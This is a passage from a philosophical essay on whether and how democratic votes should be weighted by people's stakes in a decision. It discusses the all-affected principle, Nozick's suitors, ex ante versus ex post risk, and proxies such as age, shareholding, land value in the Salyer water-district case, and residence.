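Angell expects few decisions to affect nobody's plans, though some, such as which side of the road to drive on, seem to. If Britain switched to driving on the right, people devoted to vintage cars could no longer use them, the money for new roads and cars would come out of budgets such as health care, and some people would see a threat to British identity. These points are fair, but they weaken the principle's main attraction. If effects on budgets count, nearly every decision affects a great many central plans, including those of people abroad whose work depends on trade with Britain. The principle might then include almost as many people as the rivals Angell finds too inclusive, unless people who are only slightly affected get only a small say.

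Having a say can itself be part of a person's plans. Angell and Huseby point out that people may care deeply about taking part in their state's decisions, so excluding them from a vote would affect their autonomy even if the result wouldn't. If this counted as a stake in the dam, people could gain a vote on it just by wanting one. The poet in the capital could gain a say in every decision in the country by making voting central to their plans.

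A person's stake in the dam is the difference, for them, between having the dam and keeping the river. Wanting to take part in the decision doesn't add to that stake, because people can take part whichever option wins. It gives them a stake in a separate decision about who gets to vote. That may be a good reason to give every citizen some minimum say, but it doesn't justify giving anyone a larger one.

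### The suitors

Some choices shouldn't go to a vote, however much they affect other people's plans. In Nozick's example, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Suppose she has 20 points at stake in whom she marries, and each man has 10 because he has planned his life around her. If votes were proportional to stakes, the men would have two thirds of the votes on her marriage.

Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the usual repairs don't work. Counting only Warren's essential interests doesn't exclude suitors from a woman's decision about whom to marry, since marrying the person one loves is surely part of self-development. Warren's reply that the suitors would be overriding her self-determination explains why they mustn't decide for her, but not why they mustn't have a small share in the decision. Giving her the largest share doesn't help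 either, because it would be wrong for her suitors, parents and friends to have even one vote out of 100 between them. She owes the suitors some consideration, such as turning them down kindly, but this doesn't include a vote.

The options measure does somewhat better than the plan measure here. A rejected suitor can usually marry someone else, so he may still have an adequate range of options. But in a small village he might have nobody else to marry, and that wouldn't entitle him to a vote.

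Stilz, whose definition of a central plan Angell adopts, concludes that self-determination supports protected rights to decide for oneself, even when the choice deeply affects others. These rights cover religion, speech, occupation and marriage, and duties of justice limit them. Groups can have such rights too. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, which must have upset many plans, but Stilz thinks the applicants should have no vote on admissions. Harvard has a duty of justice not to reject people because of their race, but this duty does not give outsiders a share in the decision. Similarly, the Navajo Nation may choose the language of its schools without giving a vote to the textbook sellers who would lose business.

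Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that it applies only to decisions that a group must make together. Stilz answers that the theory of rights has then already settled who takes part. This answer is a strong argument against using stakes to draw the boundaries of a group. It matters less once those boundaries are settled, because a region entitled to decide on the dam must still choose between equal and weighted votes.

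Very large stakes might explain some rights. Angell imagines a group ordering food together in which one person is severely allergic to Italian dishes, and thinks it plausible to give that person a veto over Italian food. But rights don't always belong to whoever has the most at stake. One of the suitors might lose more from being refused than the woman would from marrying him, and she still has the right to refuse.

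Rights also depend on collective decisions about which options exist. Carens, in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), agrees that the suitors should have no vote. But he points out that when Nozick was writing, in the early 1970s, the law didn't allow the woman to marry another woman, and staying single brought severe legal and social restrictions. Her right to choose was worth less because other people had already narrowed the choice. Changing the marriage law would have opened up far more for a woman who wanted to marry another woman than for a neighbour happily married to a man. The options measure can therefore show who has the most at stake in the scope of a right, even though nobody should have a say in how someone else uses it. Stilz would also stop voters from deciding some of these laws, since she thinks a democracy that denies basic freedoms loses its authority.

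Stilz also doubts that a share of influence makes people autonomous. Someone eating out with a large group of friends is autonomous if they choose their own meal, but not if the group votes on it. In a worldwide democracy of seven billion people, each person's influence would be negligible, and those who lost a vote would live under other people's decisions. In her view, people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a common enterprise and to its way of making decisions. She can accept her department's choice of a new colleague even when she disagrees with it, because she values making these choices together. By contrast, if the United States had annexed its zone of Germany after 1945 because the far more numerous Americans outvoted the Germans in a joint referendum, having equal votes wouldn't have made the Germans self-governing.

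Weighted votes partly answer this argument. Under either autonomy measure, the farmer in the dam case has more than half the votes and so would control the outcome. The Germans might have blocked the annexation if votes had been proportional to stakes, although Stilz would say they shouldn't have needed to win a vote. Weights help least in very large electorates. Even with a thousand times the average stake, one person among seven billion would have almost no influence.

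Stilz often prefers to protect outsiders by limiting what the insiders may do. She imagines factories in Peru polluting the air in Bolivia. A joint vote might not help, because 30 million Peruvians who wanted to keep their jobs could outvote 10 million Bolivians, so an international commission to which the Bolivians could appeal might be fairer. Her example is a stronger objection to equal votes than to votes weighted by stakes. If each Bolivian had more than three times as much at stake as each Peruvian, the Bolivians would win a weighted vote. But if they had only twice as much at stake, they would lose, and the pollution might make some of them ill. A right against serious harm would protect them without anyone adding up the stakes on each side, though someone would still have to judge which harms are serious.

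## Measuring before the decision or after its effects are known

The tables for the dam score each option as if its outcome were known. People in a real region would have to guess whether the dam would hold, the cheap water would arrive, and the guide would come to like the new job. Whether stakes consist of welfare, interests or autonomy, anyone measuring them has to choose between using what might happen (ex ante) and what did happen (ex post).

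### Three numbers for one resident

Suppose the dam has a 1 percent chance of failing, which would cost the downstream resident 99 units, and otherwise brings the resident cheap water worth 1 unit. Let u(x) be the resident's score with the dam and u(y) the score with the river left alone. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The resident's stake could then be any of these:

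- The net expected difference, |E[u(x) − u(y)]|, lets possible gains and losses cancel. It is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.
- The expected size of the change, E|u(x) − u(y)|, drops the minus signs before averaging. It is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98.
- The realised change is |u(x) − u(y)| in the outcome that actually happens. It is 99 if the dam fails and 1 if it holds.

The net expected difference measures how strongly the resident should favor one option, given what people know when they vote. The expected size measures how much the decision is likely to change the resident's life, for better or worse. The realised change measures how much the decision actually changed it.

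The farmer loses 60 units whatever happens to the dam, so all three numbers are 60. The first two numbers differ only when the same option might either help or hurt a person. With two options, the gap between these numbers is always twice what knowing the outcome in advance would be worth to a person who could choose alone. If the resident could choose alone and knew whether the dam would hold, the resident would accept a sound dam and refuse a faulty one, for an expected gain of 0.99. Without that knowledge the expected gain would be 0, so the knowledge is worth 0.99, half the gap between 1.98 and 0.

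A person with a small net stake and a large expected change therefore has little reason to care how today's vote goes, but good reason to want an independent inspection first. This is a stronger argument for giving the resident a hearing and a copy of the engineers' report than for giving them extra votes.

Weighting votes by the expected size of the change can also produce bad results, as adding a person's gains to their losses did with interests. If the chance of failure is 0.9 percent, the resident's expected change is about 1.88 units, so the resident would outvote someone certain to lose 1 unit, even though the resident's expected net gain is only 0.1. The expected net gain or loss is therefore the better weight for a single vote under uncertainty.

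But the net figure is sensitive to the probabilities. If the developers' engineer puts the risk at one in a thousand, the resident expects to gain 0.9 units. If the resident's own engineer puts it at one in fifty, the resident expects to lose 1. One is a gain and the other a loss, but they are almost the same size, so officials could set the resident's weight without settling which engineer is right. This would be harder if one estimate were close to 1 percent, which would make the net stake nearly zero, or if the estimates differed by much more, as estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe do.

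### The circularity problem

The realised change comes too late to determine who votes. Goodin's puzzle is that nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the vote was over. This is partly a problem of timing, but it would remain even if everyone could predict the result of every possible vote.

If people count as affected only when a decision changes their present situation, either of two rival electorates can turn out to be right, or none can. For example, a region might have money for one clinic, to go in either of two villages. If only the first village votes, it gives itself the clinic and nobody else's situation changes, so the first village turns out to have been the right electorate. By the same reasoning, the second village would have been the right electorate if it had voted alone. If the region is placing a waste dump instead, a village that votes alone sends it to the other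 village, so only the people who didn't vote are affected. If both villages vote, the one that escapes the dump is unaffected and shouldn't have voted.

Goodin's 2007 article describes the circularity in general terms. The all-affected principle is supposed to settle who votes, but whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin's solution, as Angell quotes it, is to give a vote to all interests "possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda".

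Counting every possible decision gives both villages a vote, since either could get the dump. Counting every possible agenda stops whoever writes the list of options from shrinking the electorate by listing only sites that would affect the second village. But it also gives the whole world a vote, because almost any proposal could have been on the list.

Arrhenius argues that measuring stakes as the difference between the options is enough to break the circle. If one policy would leave a group 10 units worse off and the other would not affect it, the group has 10 units at stake whichever passes. People who would have a stake only in a choice between other options get no say in this one.

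This is a good answer once the options are fixed. Setting the agenda can be treated as a separate decision with its own stakes. The second village has a large stake in whether the list includes sites elsewhere, so it should have a say in writing the list. This doesn't mean that everyone in the world who might have appeared on some imaginable list should have a say too.

Arrhenius also answers a worry about a different regress. Suppose three people each have 1 unit at stake in a choice between A and B. One supports A, another supports B, and the third person's vote will decide. That vote affects the other two, so perhaps all three should first vote on how the third person should vote, and so on forever. But the earlier vote would have the same two possible results and the same stakes as the original one, so it would give each person the same influence and no new claim.

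### Possible, probable and actual effects

Arrhenius discusses the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which stood on the south coast of Sweden, across the water from Copenhagen and within 40 kilometres of the whole city. The Swedish parliament controlled where the plant went, and the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice, although they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. No such accident happened, so if we count only the accidents that actually occurred, the Danes had nothing at stake. That is hard to accept, since a million of them lived near the reactor.

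*Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen, 2012) defends counting only people who are actually affected against Goodin's charge that the idea is incoherent. Angell's life plan principle also refers to actual effects, but it concerns plans that decisions will affect, so anyone applying it before a vote has to predict those effects.

Several theorists look for a position between actual and possible effects. Lagerspetz criticizes a version of the all-affected principle that covers adults whose interests a decision is "likely" to affect significantly. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. A test of likelihood may leave out the downstream resident, whose risk of ruin is only 1 percent, but Hultin Rosenberg's test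 includes the resident because a dam failure is foreseeable. Foreseeability is the better test for rare disasters, but it gives the same say to someone with a 1 percent risk as to someone with a 50 percent risk.

Letting influence rise with probability, as Arrhenius suggests, is more natural. The resident's possible loss of 99 units then counts for 0.99, and a stranger abroad with a one in a billion chance of the same loss counts for about a ten-millionth of a unit. The stranger is possibly affected and has a say in principle, but it is too small to matter. If a billion people each had a one in a million chance of losing 99 units, their stakes would total 99,000 units. That total is appropriate, since the decision would be expected to ruin about a thousand of them.

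Goodin argues that a probability weight is unnecessary. As Lagerspetz reports the argument, including people with no stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and cancel each other out. If a thousand people have something at stake and a million don't, the million should split about evenly and leave the thousand to decide. Lagerspetz objects that people without a stake often vote from prejudice or mistaken ideas of their interests. They do, but the argument would fail even if they voted at random. Random votes cancel out as a share of the total, but among a million of them, one side's lead is usually in the hundreds and often above a thousand. If the thousand people with a stake all agreed, they would still lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the larger group would lose about two times in five.

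Angell and Huseby leave open whether actual, probable or possible effects should count. For assigning votes, the case for probable effects is strongest. Officials can estimate them before the vote, they don't depend on its result, and using them keeps remote possibilities from outweighing serious risks.

### What realised stakes are good for

If a region held a ballot on the dam and waited ten years to weight each vote by what had happened to the voter, the weights would come too late to affect whether the dam was built. The region would also have seen the effects of only one option. A realised stake compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If a drought would have driven the resident out of the valley without the dam's water, the resident gained far more than the water bills show.

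Realised stakes can also be used to set compensation. If the dam fails, the resident has lost 99 units, and full compensation must cover that loss, not the earlier estimate of 0.99. A promise to pay also changes stakes before the decision. If the resident trusts the region to make good the whole loss, the dam offers a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 1 percent chance of breaking even, for a net stake of 0.99 in favor of it. The risk has passed to the region, which now faces an expected cost of 0.99. The promise doesn't help the resident if the failure kills them. If the dam holds, a rule that pays only for realised losses gives nothing to people who spent decades worrying about it, so there is a case for paying them something for bearing the risk.

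People can also ask a court or tribunal to review a decision after it is made. In Oregon, according to Willamette University's (2015) summary of a case brought by the company Devin Oil, people "adversely affected by" certain land-use decisions may appeal them if officials made them without a public hearing. The approved use must impinge on the person's property or personal interests, and disliking the decision isn't enough. Under this test, the farmer could appeal but the poet in the capital could not. The test is much easier to apply than a voting weight, because the tribunal only has to decide whether someone may appeal, not how many votes they should have.

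Finally, realised stakes help people hold decision makers to account. Owen concludes that the all-affected principle determines whom decision makers owe a justification, rather than who belongs to the electorate of an existing state. Decision makers can give that justification after the event, when everybody can see who is owed one. But realised losses are a poor measure of blame in any single case. Officials who carefully accepted a 1 percent risk and were unlucky may deserve less blame than officials who ignored a 20 percent risk and were lucky. A long record is more informative. If planners gave each of 200 dams a 1 percent chance of failing and ten of them failed, there is little reason to trust the planners' next estimate.

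### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists disagree in a similar way about how to judge risky policies. Ex ante assessment means working out each person's prospects and then combining them. Ex post assessment means judging each possible final outcome as a whole, including how equal it is, and then averaging over the outcomes. The order matters a great deal to somebody who cares about equality, but not to somebody who only adds up welfare, because expected total welfare equals the sum of each person's expected welfare.

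The central result is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It uses the ex ante Pareto principle, which holds that one policy is better than another if it gives everybody better prospects. If individuals and society both rank risky policies by expected utility, and society respects ex ante Pareto, then society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities, as *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) summarises the theorem. If utility measures welfare, ranking by a sum gives no reason to prefer the more equal of two outcomes with the same total.

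A two-person lottery shows why. It comes from Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, and the numbers are the welfare of the first person and then the second:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Policy 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Each person expects 5 units under either policy. If they care only about expected welfare, both people are indifferent between the policies, so if we respect their prospects, the policies are equally good. If it doesn't matter which person is which, then the outcome 10, 0 is as good as 0, 10. Policy 1 therefore leads to an equally good outcome however the coin lands, and the policy must be as good as that outcome. It follows that 10, 0 is as good as 5, 5. Anyone who thinks the equal outcome is better has to reject one of these steps, most obviously the first, about prospects.

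Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject that step. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. One medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The other gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other severely impaired (utility 0.65), and each child has an even chance of being the one with perfect sight. This risky medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so it is better by ex ante Pareto.

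Teresa cares about equality as well as total welfare. If she knew which of Adam and Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine for the other's sake. She therefore knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she had full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it irrational to choose differently just because she lacks it.

Teresa might say to each child that she did the best she could for them with what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply by imagining that each child has a guardian. Both guardians would accept the gamble if they knew only the odds, but a guardian's role is to represent the child's real interests, and a better-informed guardian would do this better. Teresa can be sure that if both guardians were fully informed, one would object. If she could easily have found out which child would lose and didn't, she could hardly defend herself to that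 child by citing her ignorance.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* also challenges the principle, arguing that its definition is incomplete. A person's prospects depend on how we pick the person out. "Adam" has an expected utility of 0.825 from the risky medicine, but "the child who will end up with worse sight" is certain to get 0.65. On the reading the paper favors, a policy is better for everyone only if it is better however we pick people out, so the risky medicine is not better for everyone.

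The US Preventive Services Task Force faced a real decision of this kind in 2009, when it considered routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties. It judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and recommended against routine screening. Screening would have helped women with undetected cancer, who were among those who would end up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out complications, such as each woman's freedom to choose for herself, but the Task Force did treat each woman's prospects as decisive.

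The best reply concerns that freedom. Cibinel defends ex ante Pareto in cases where everybody has the same evidence, understands what is good for them and has a reasonable attitude to risk. If both people in the lottery like risk and want Policy 1, overriding them seems disrespectful, and it seems just as bad if both dislike risk and want Policy 2. Cibinel concludes that welfare can't be all that matters in judging an outcome. Whether 10, 0 is better than 5, 5 depends partly on whether the people wanted to gamble. If Adam and Bill were adults who both asked for the risky medicine, Teresa would no longer have to prefer the safe one in every case, and the argument from full information would fail.

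Cibinel points out that any theory that respects people's attitudes to risk, as this reply does, must either neglect the value of welfare in an important respect or, in choices that involve no risk, give some people's welfare priority because of how they feel about gambling. The reply also doesn't help with Adam and Bill as originally described, since Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made them children so that respect for their choices wouldn't be relevant. The reply is strongest when people choose their own risks, and there is more reason to go by final outcomes when somebody else chooses for them.

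### When everybody votes for the gamble

This dispute matters for voting by stakes. Suppose the dam is certain to ruin one of a hundred households and benefit the other 99, but no one can tell which one it will ruin. All the households start at 100 units. The ruined one would fall to 1 and the others would rise to 101.2. Each household expects to gain about 0.2 units, so all of them vote for the dam, and no weighting of their votes can change the result.

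With prioritarian weighting, using square roots, the ruined household falls from 10 to 1, so its stake is 9. Each of the others gains about 0.06, for a total of 5.9. If the households had known which of them the dam would ruin, the weighted vote would have rejected it by 9 to 5.9. The result would be the same whichever household it was, so the region can work it out without knowing which one will be ruined. But when everyone runs a risk and thinks it worth taking, everyone votes for it, so weighting the votes doesn't protect those who end up worst off.

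Compensation can protect whoever loses. If each of the 99 lucky households gave up 1 unit, the ruined household would be back at 100 and the others would still have 100.2. If money can make up for the loss, promising this compensation before the vote improves everyone's prospects compared with keeping the river, and leaves nobody worse off in the end.

The case is different if the dam would flood either all hundred households or none. People who knew which would happen would accept the dam if it flooded none and refuse it if it flooded all. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together, because no single choice is best whatever happens.

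Some theorists try to combine parts of both views. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that someone who judges by final outcomes can still value a fair lottery. Bardier and colleagues propose including the fairness of people's chances in the assessment of final outcomes, so that losing a fair draw counts differently from never having had a chance.

Fair chances raise a question about timing. Suppose two people want a prize that can't be divided. Tossing a coin gives them equal prospects, which seems fairer than handing the prize to one of them. But once the coin has landed, their prospects are unequal again, so fairness might seem to require another toss, and then another. *Assessing risky social situations* reports that the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer this by calculating prospects at one relevant time and letting later decisions depend on what has already happened. Voting weights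 need a fixed date for the same reason, since otherwise people could ask for the stakes to be measured again after each new geological survey.

### Weights fixed before the issues are known

That date can be much earlier than the dam proposal. A constitution or treaty usually assigns votes before anybody knows which issues will come up. When the weights are set this early, the expected size of the change is the right measure, as long as voters will know how each motion affects them by the time they vote. Suppose a council member would gain 10 units from half of all future motions and lose 10 from the other half. The average net change is 0, but the member should still get a vote, because they will have 10 units at stake in every motion and will know which side to take. If voters will still be uncertain when they vote, the net figure is the right measure.

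In a 2006 paper on the voting weights of nations, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which fixed weights would give the highest expected total welfare in a union where each country sends one representative. A country's weight should reflect how much its citizens, taken together, can expect to gain when their representative wins the vote, which depends on how much they agree with each other. Suppose each citizen has 1 unit at stake in every issue and the representative follows the majority. If citizens form their views independently, the majority will outnumber the minority by about 1,600 on average in a country of four million, and by about 800 in a country of one million. The larger country should then have only twice the weight, despite having four times the people. If everyone within each country always wants the same thing, the larger one should have four times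 the weight.

Fixing weights early makes them harder to manipulate, because people can't exaggerate their stakes to win a particular vote if they don't yet know what it will be. But fixed weights miss rare, very large stakes. Suppose the farmer has 60 units at stake in the dam and 1 unit in each of 19 other decisions, while a shopkeeper has 4 in each of the twenty. The farmer's average is 3.95 and the shopkeeper's is 4, so weights based on these averages give them almost the same say on the dam, even though the farmer has fifteen times as much at stake in it.

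Ordinary democracies accept this loss of accuracy. Goodin observes, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), that some laws affect citizens much more than others, yet people think each citizen should have the same single vote on all of them. He would consider giving outsiders a standing vote on all of a state's laws if enough of those laws affect them. If only particular kinds of law affect them, he would consider giving them a vote on just those kinds, much as federal systems divide authority by subject.

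Others would set new weights for every issue. In Heyd and Segal (2002), *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*, citizens vote twice. They first say how much weight each category of people should have, and the average of their answers becomes that category's weight. Then they vote on the issue itself. On abortion, for example, some citizens might give women more weight than men. Heyd and Segal offer this as an idealised model rather than an electoral reform, and they wouldn't use it to elect representatives, whose power covers too many issues for special weights to make sense.

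Heyd and Segal's scheme could recognise the farmer's stake in the dam, but citizens would set the weights when they already had a good idea of who was on which side. Heyd and Segal assume that people won't know how the members of each group will vote, which is doubtful for a dam. A supporter could easily guess how the farmers in the valley would vote and give them a low weight. As with a list of interests, a region could reduce the problem by adopting a rule before anyone proposed a dam, such as giving ten votes to each household on land that would be flooded.

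## Age, property and residence as substitutes for measurement

Most institutions that weight influence by stakes use a fact that officials can check, such as a date of birth, a shareholding or an address, as a proxy for the stake itself. For example, officials could use a map to give ten votes to each household on land that a reservoir would cover, without scoring anyone's welfare, interests or autonomy. The main alternative is to let people reveal their stakes by how they distribute a limited supply of votes across decisions.

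### Age

Proposals to weight votes by age drew new attention after the 2016 Brexit referendum. *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens* (Bengtson and Albertsen, 2023) reports a poll in which a third of British voters thought people over 70 should have no say in major decisions. It also cites a 2018 forecast that the majority for leaving would disappear by January 2019 even if nobody changed their mind, because older voters were dying and younger ones were reaching voting age.

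Angell argues for giving young people more voting power. The argument starts from Christiano's claim that members of a modern society have roughly equal stakes in how it goes. Angell accepts this for any given year, but points out that a voter who dies halfway through a parliament lives under only some of its decisions. Parliaments also pass laws that their successors find hard to change, so one election can affect people for decades. Angell concludes that people with more years ahead of them have more at stake, and would reduce each person's voting weight gradually with age. A 15-year-old capable of running their own life would get a vote that counts for more than an 18-year-old's.

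Angell doesn't set a rate for the decline, because it depends on how long the effects of decisions last. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose an election makes a difference of 1 unit to everybody in its first year, and that a 20-year-old has 60 years left to live and a 70-year-old has 15. Their total stakes are:

| How fast the effects fade | 20-year-old | 70-year-old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
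| Not at all | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| By 10 percent a year | 10.0 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| By half each year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

Remaining years of life are a good proxy for a person's stakes only when a decision is hard to undo. Even if the decision's effects fade by just 10 percent a year, the young person should have only about a quarter more weight than the older one.

Multiplying a yearly effect by the number of years measures stakes by welfare, as Bentham's measure does. Measuring autonomy by a person's options would also tend to favor the young. Measuring it by their plans might not, because a 70-year-old who has just retired to the coast may have a more settled plan than a 20-year-old who hasn't chosen a career.

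The table is based on the assumption that a year of effects matters equally at every age. Bengtson and Albertsen make a similar assumption when they conclude that most people aged 70 or over should have less weight in most decisions. They suppose that younger people's greater interest in education may balance older people's greater interest in health care, so that the two groups differ only in how long the effects will last for them. They would not take the vote away altogether, because that would leave older people no chance to protect their interests.

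This balance disappears when people vote on a single policy. Suppose a state proposes to cut pensions by €3,000 a year and workers' contributions by €1,000 a year, with a 10 percent chance each year that a later government reverses the change. The 70-year-old, who would live another 15 years, can expect to lose about €23,800. The 20-year-old, who would work for 47 years and then draw a pension for 13, can expect to gain about €9,800. The older person has more than twice as much at stake, despite having a quarter as many years left.

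Health care decisions can be even more lopsided. If closing a hospital ward raised the 70-year-old's risk of dying soon by 1 percentage point and the 20-year-old's by 0.01 points, they would lose an expected 0.15 and 0.006 years of life, a ratio of 25 to 1. Age weighting is therefore most plausible for lasting decisions that affect all ages about equally in any given year, and least plausible for a referendum on pensions. Angell claims only that age weights usually come closer to people's real stakes than equal votes do. That may be true of general elections, but it is less likely where pensions and health care dominate the budget.

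Other theorists give a reason to weight votes the opposite way. As Bengtson and Albertsen report, Poama and Volacu point out that voters can undo the result of one election at the next, and that older people have fewer elections left in which to try. Angell objects to a related proposal, a bonus for each person's last election, with the example of two men. One dies at the end of a four-year parliament, and the other dies four weeks into the next. The bonus would give the second man extra weight in an election that affects him for four weeks, but none in the earlier one, which affects him for four years. This is a good objection to the bonus, but it doesn't address the point about undoing decisions. The table can account for that point, since the effects of a decision fade faster if it is easier to undo. This brings the weights of young and old closer together without giving older people more.

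Axel Gosseries, in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), compares having few years left to live with being about to leave the country. Several electoral systems give less weight to citizens who live abroad, possibly because decisions at home affect them less. But he notes that the same reasoning would also give people of the same age different weights by sex or skin colour, since women and socially advantaged racial groups tend to live longer.

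Gosseries also doubts that young voters always represent the interests of their older selves. Suppose young people prefer pensions that depend on what each person has paid in, while older people prefer guaranteed benefits. If people's views change as they age, today's pensioners may know better than today's young people what the young will want at 70. This doubt concerns the direction of people's interests rather than the size of their stakes. It still matters because giving young people more weight leads to better outcomes only if they judge their long-term interests correctly.

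Finally, a weight based on remaining years gives less power to people whose lives are short because of poverty or injustice. Angell's answer is to give everyone the same number of votes over a lifetime. In Angell's example, Art lives through five elections and Bart through four, each has 100 votes, and their stakes decline with age:

| Election | Art | Bart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 30 |
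| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.7 | – |

Art and Bart have equal lifetime totals of votes, and each gets fewer votes per election as he ages. But in the first election Bart has more votes than Art, even though Art will live with the result for longer. Equal lifetime totals therefore conflict with the idea behind age weighting, that people with more time ahead of them should have more say.

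### Shares and land

Shareholder votes are an unusually exact proxy for financial stakes. Typically each share carries one vote. If a decision changes the price of a share by d, a person with n shares gains or loses n × d. Someone with ten times as many shares therefore has ten times as much money at stake, whatever d is. This means votes can be weighted without predicting the effects of a decision.

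Votes in proportion to shares reflect only financial stakes, and only those of shareholders. A retired teacher with all their savings in 1,000 shares may have more welfare at stake than a billionaire with 10,000, but has a tenth of the votes. Workers have no vote on whether their factory closes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite shareholder votes as a common use of unequal weights, but they also list the capitalist firm among the associations that most often violate their principle. To the objection that workers who dislike how a firm is run can leave, they answer that quitting a job is usually very costly. Shareholders in a listed company, who do have votes, can leave more easily because they can sell their shares in minutes.

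Some US water districts have weighted votes by land ownership. The best-known example is the district in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), which supplied water to 193,000 acres of California farmland. Only landowners could elect its board, and they had one vote for each $100 of their land's assessed value. The largest landowner, the J. G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes. Of the 77 people who lived in the district, 18 were children and most of the rest worked for one of the four corporations that farmed 85 percent of the land. Almost none of these residents could vote, and neither could farmers who leased land rather than owning it.

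The Court upheld these rules by six votes to three, holding that one person, one vote did not apply to a body with such a narrow purpose and such a disproportionate effect on landowners. California therefore needed only a rational basis for its rules, and the Court held that it had one because landowners paid the district's costs. For one project, landowners owed $13.26 an acre, so Boswell owed $817,685, while three owners with less than four acres between them owed $46 in total and had one vote each. The Court added that if being affected were enough for a vote, people in distant cities who bought the district's produce might claim one too. It accepted the exclusion of leaseholders partly because large landowners could otherwise have given short leases to loyal employees to gain their votes.

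The proxy was quite an accurate measure of who paid for the project. Boswell paid about $22 per vote, and the three small owners paid about $15. Small owners were also protected because a project needed a majority of the voters as well as a majority of the votes.

Justice Douglas argued in dissent that the residents had something at stake besides the bill. In 1969 a flood covered 88,000 acres of the district. The board, which Boswell dominated, voted 6 to 4 to shelve a proposal to divert the water to another lake basin. Douglas wrote that Boswell had leased farmland in that basin and that flooding it would have disrupted the next season's crops. The home of Ellison, a resident who owned no farmland, stood 15½ feet below the flood's highest level. Douglas thought that everyone whom bad flood control could harm should have an equal vote.

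Assessed land value comes closest to willingness to pay, because it reflects how much money an owner has at stake. It misses the residents' homes and lives, which an interest-based measure would put first. Flanigan and colleagues found that voting can tolerate rough weights, but their finding covers only weights that are wrong by a limited factor. Giving Ellison no votes underestimates Ellison's stake by an infinite factor. A proxy can also measure one stake accurately and still give power to someone who has a larger stake in the opposite result. If Douglas was right, Boswell used the votes it held for land inside the district to protect crops on land it leased elsewhere.

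Equal votes might not have protected the residents either. If the district's roughly 375 landowners and 59 adult residents had each had one vote, the residents would have held about one vote in seven. A right to flood protection, or a veto for people whose homes were at risk, would probably have protected them better.

The Court asked only whether California's choice was rational, so the ruling isn't evidence that land value measures stakes well. Its reasoning also depends on the district's narrow purpose. In *Schindler v. Palo Verde Irrigation Dist.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal considered another irrigation district, which gave one vote for each $100 of assessed property. In a case before the California Supreme Court, a district with much broader powers gave landowners, including corporations, one vote for each dollar. As a district takes on more functions, its decisions affect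 residents in more ways, and land value becomes a worse proxy for their stakes.

People with more property may even have less at stake in some decisions. Angell notes that if a government cuts education or health care, rich people can buy these services privately, while poor people often can't. Weighting votes on such cuts by property would give the most power to the people who depend least on the result.

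### Residence

Nearly every election uses residence as a proxy for stakes. People who live inside a boundary usually get one vote, sometimes after a waiting period, and people outside it get none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue for leaving local questions to local voters partly because deciding them all nationally would respect everyone equally but not very much.

Robert Goodin, in another chapter of Bowman's collection, explains why living close together once mattered so much. Neighbours are likely to deal with each other more often, on more subjects and with more serious consequences, and they can be more certain of having to do so. Residence is mainly a proxy for an interest-based stake, because it indicates how many of a person's interests a local decision is likely to affect and how deeply. It also reflects people's plans, which often depend on where they live. The proxy would have worked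 well in a place like seventeenth-century Graubünden, a mountain republic that Goodin treats as nearly cut off from the outside world. It works less well when trade, war and pollution affect people far away.

In the dam case, a vote in the valley would include the farmer but exclude the downstream resident if the district ended above the resident's town, and the guide if the guide lived outside the valley. Extending the vote to everyone along the river would include all three, but also many people with nothing at stake. Goodin would go back to how often and how deeply people deal with each other, but admits that deciding how much is enough takes judgment, which brings back much of the work that using residence was supposed to avoid.

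Residence can also be an outdated measure of someone's stakes. Someone who plans to emigrate the day after an election can vote in it, while someone who arrived the day before usually can't. Gosseries thinks that past residence shows how well people know a place, while future residence is a better guide to how much they need protection from its government. He concludes that making newcomers wait for the vote is worse than quickly taking it away from people who have left.

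### Weights between states

In European Parliament elections, how much a person's vote counts depends on which country they vote in. Gosseries reports that in 2019 each Maltese member represented about 80,000 people and each German member more than 850,000, so a vote in Malta had over ten times the weight of a vote in Germany. The average Maltese citizen is unlikely to have had ten times as much at stake in European law. The better justification for the extra weight is that a small country needs several members for its range of views to be heard at all, which is a reason to depart from proportionality.

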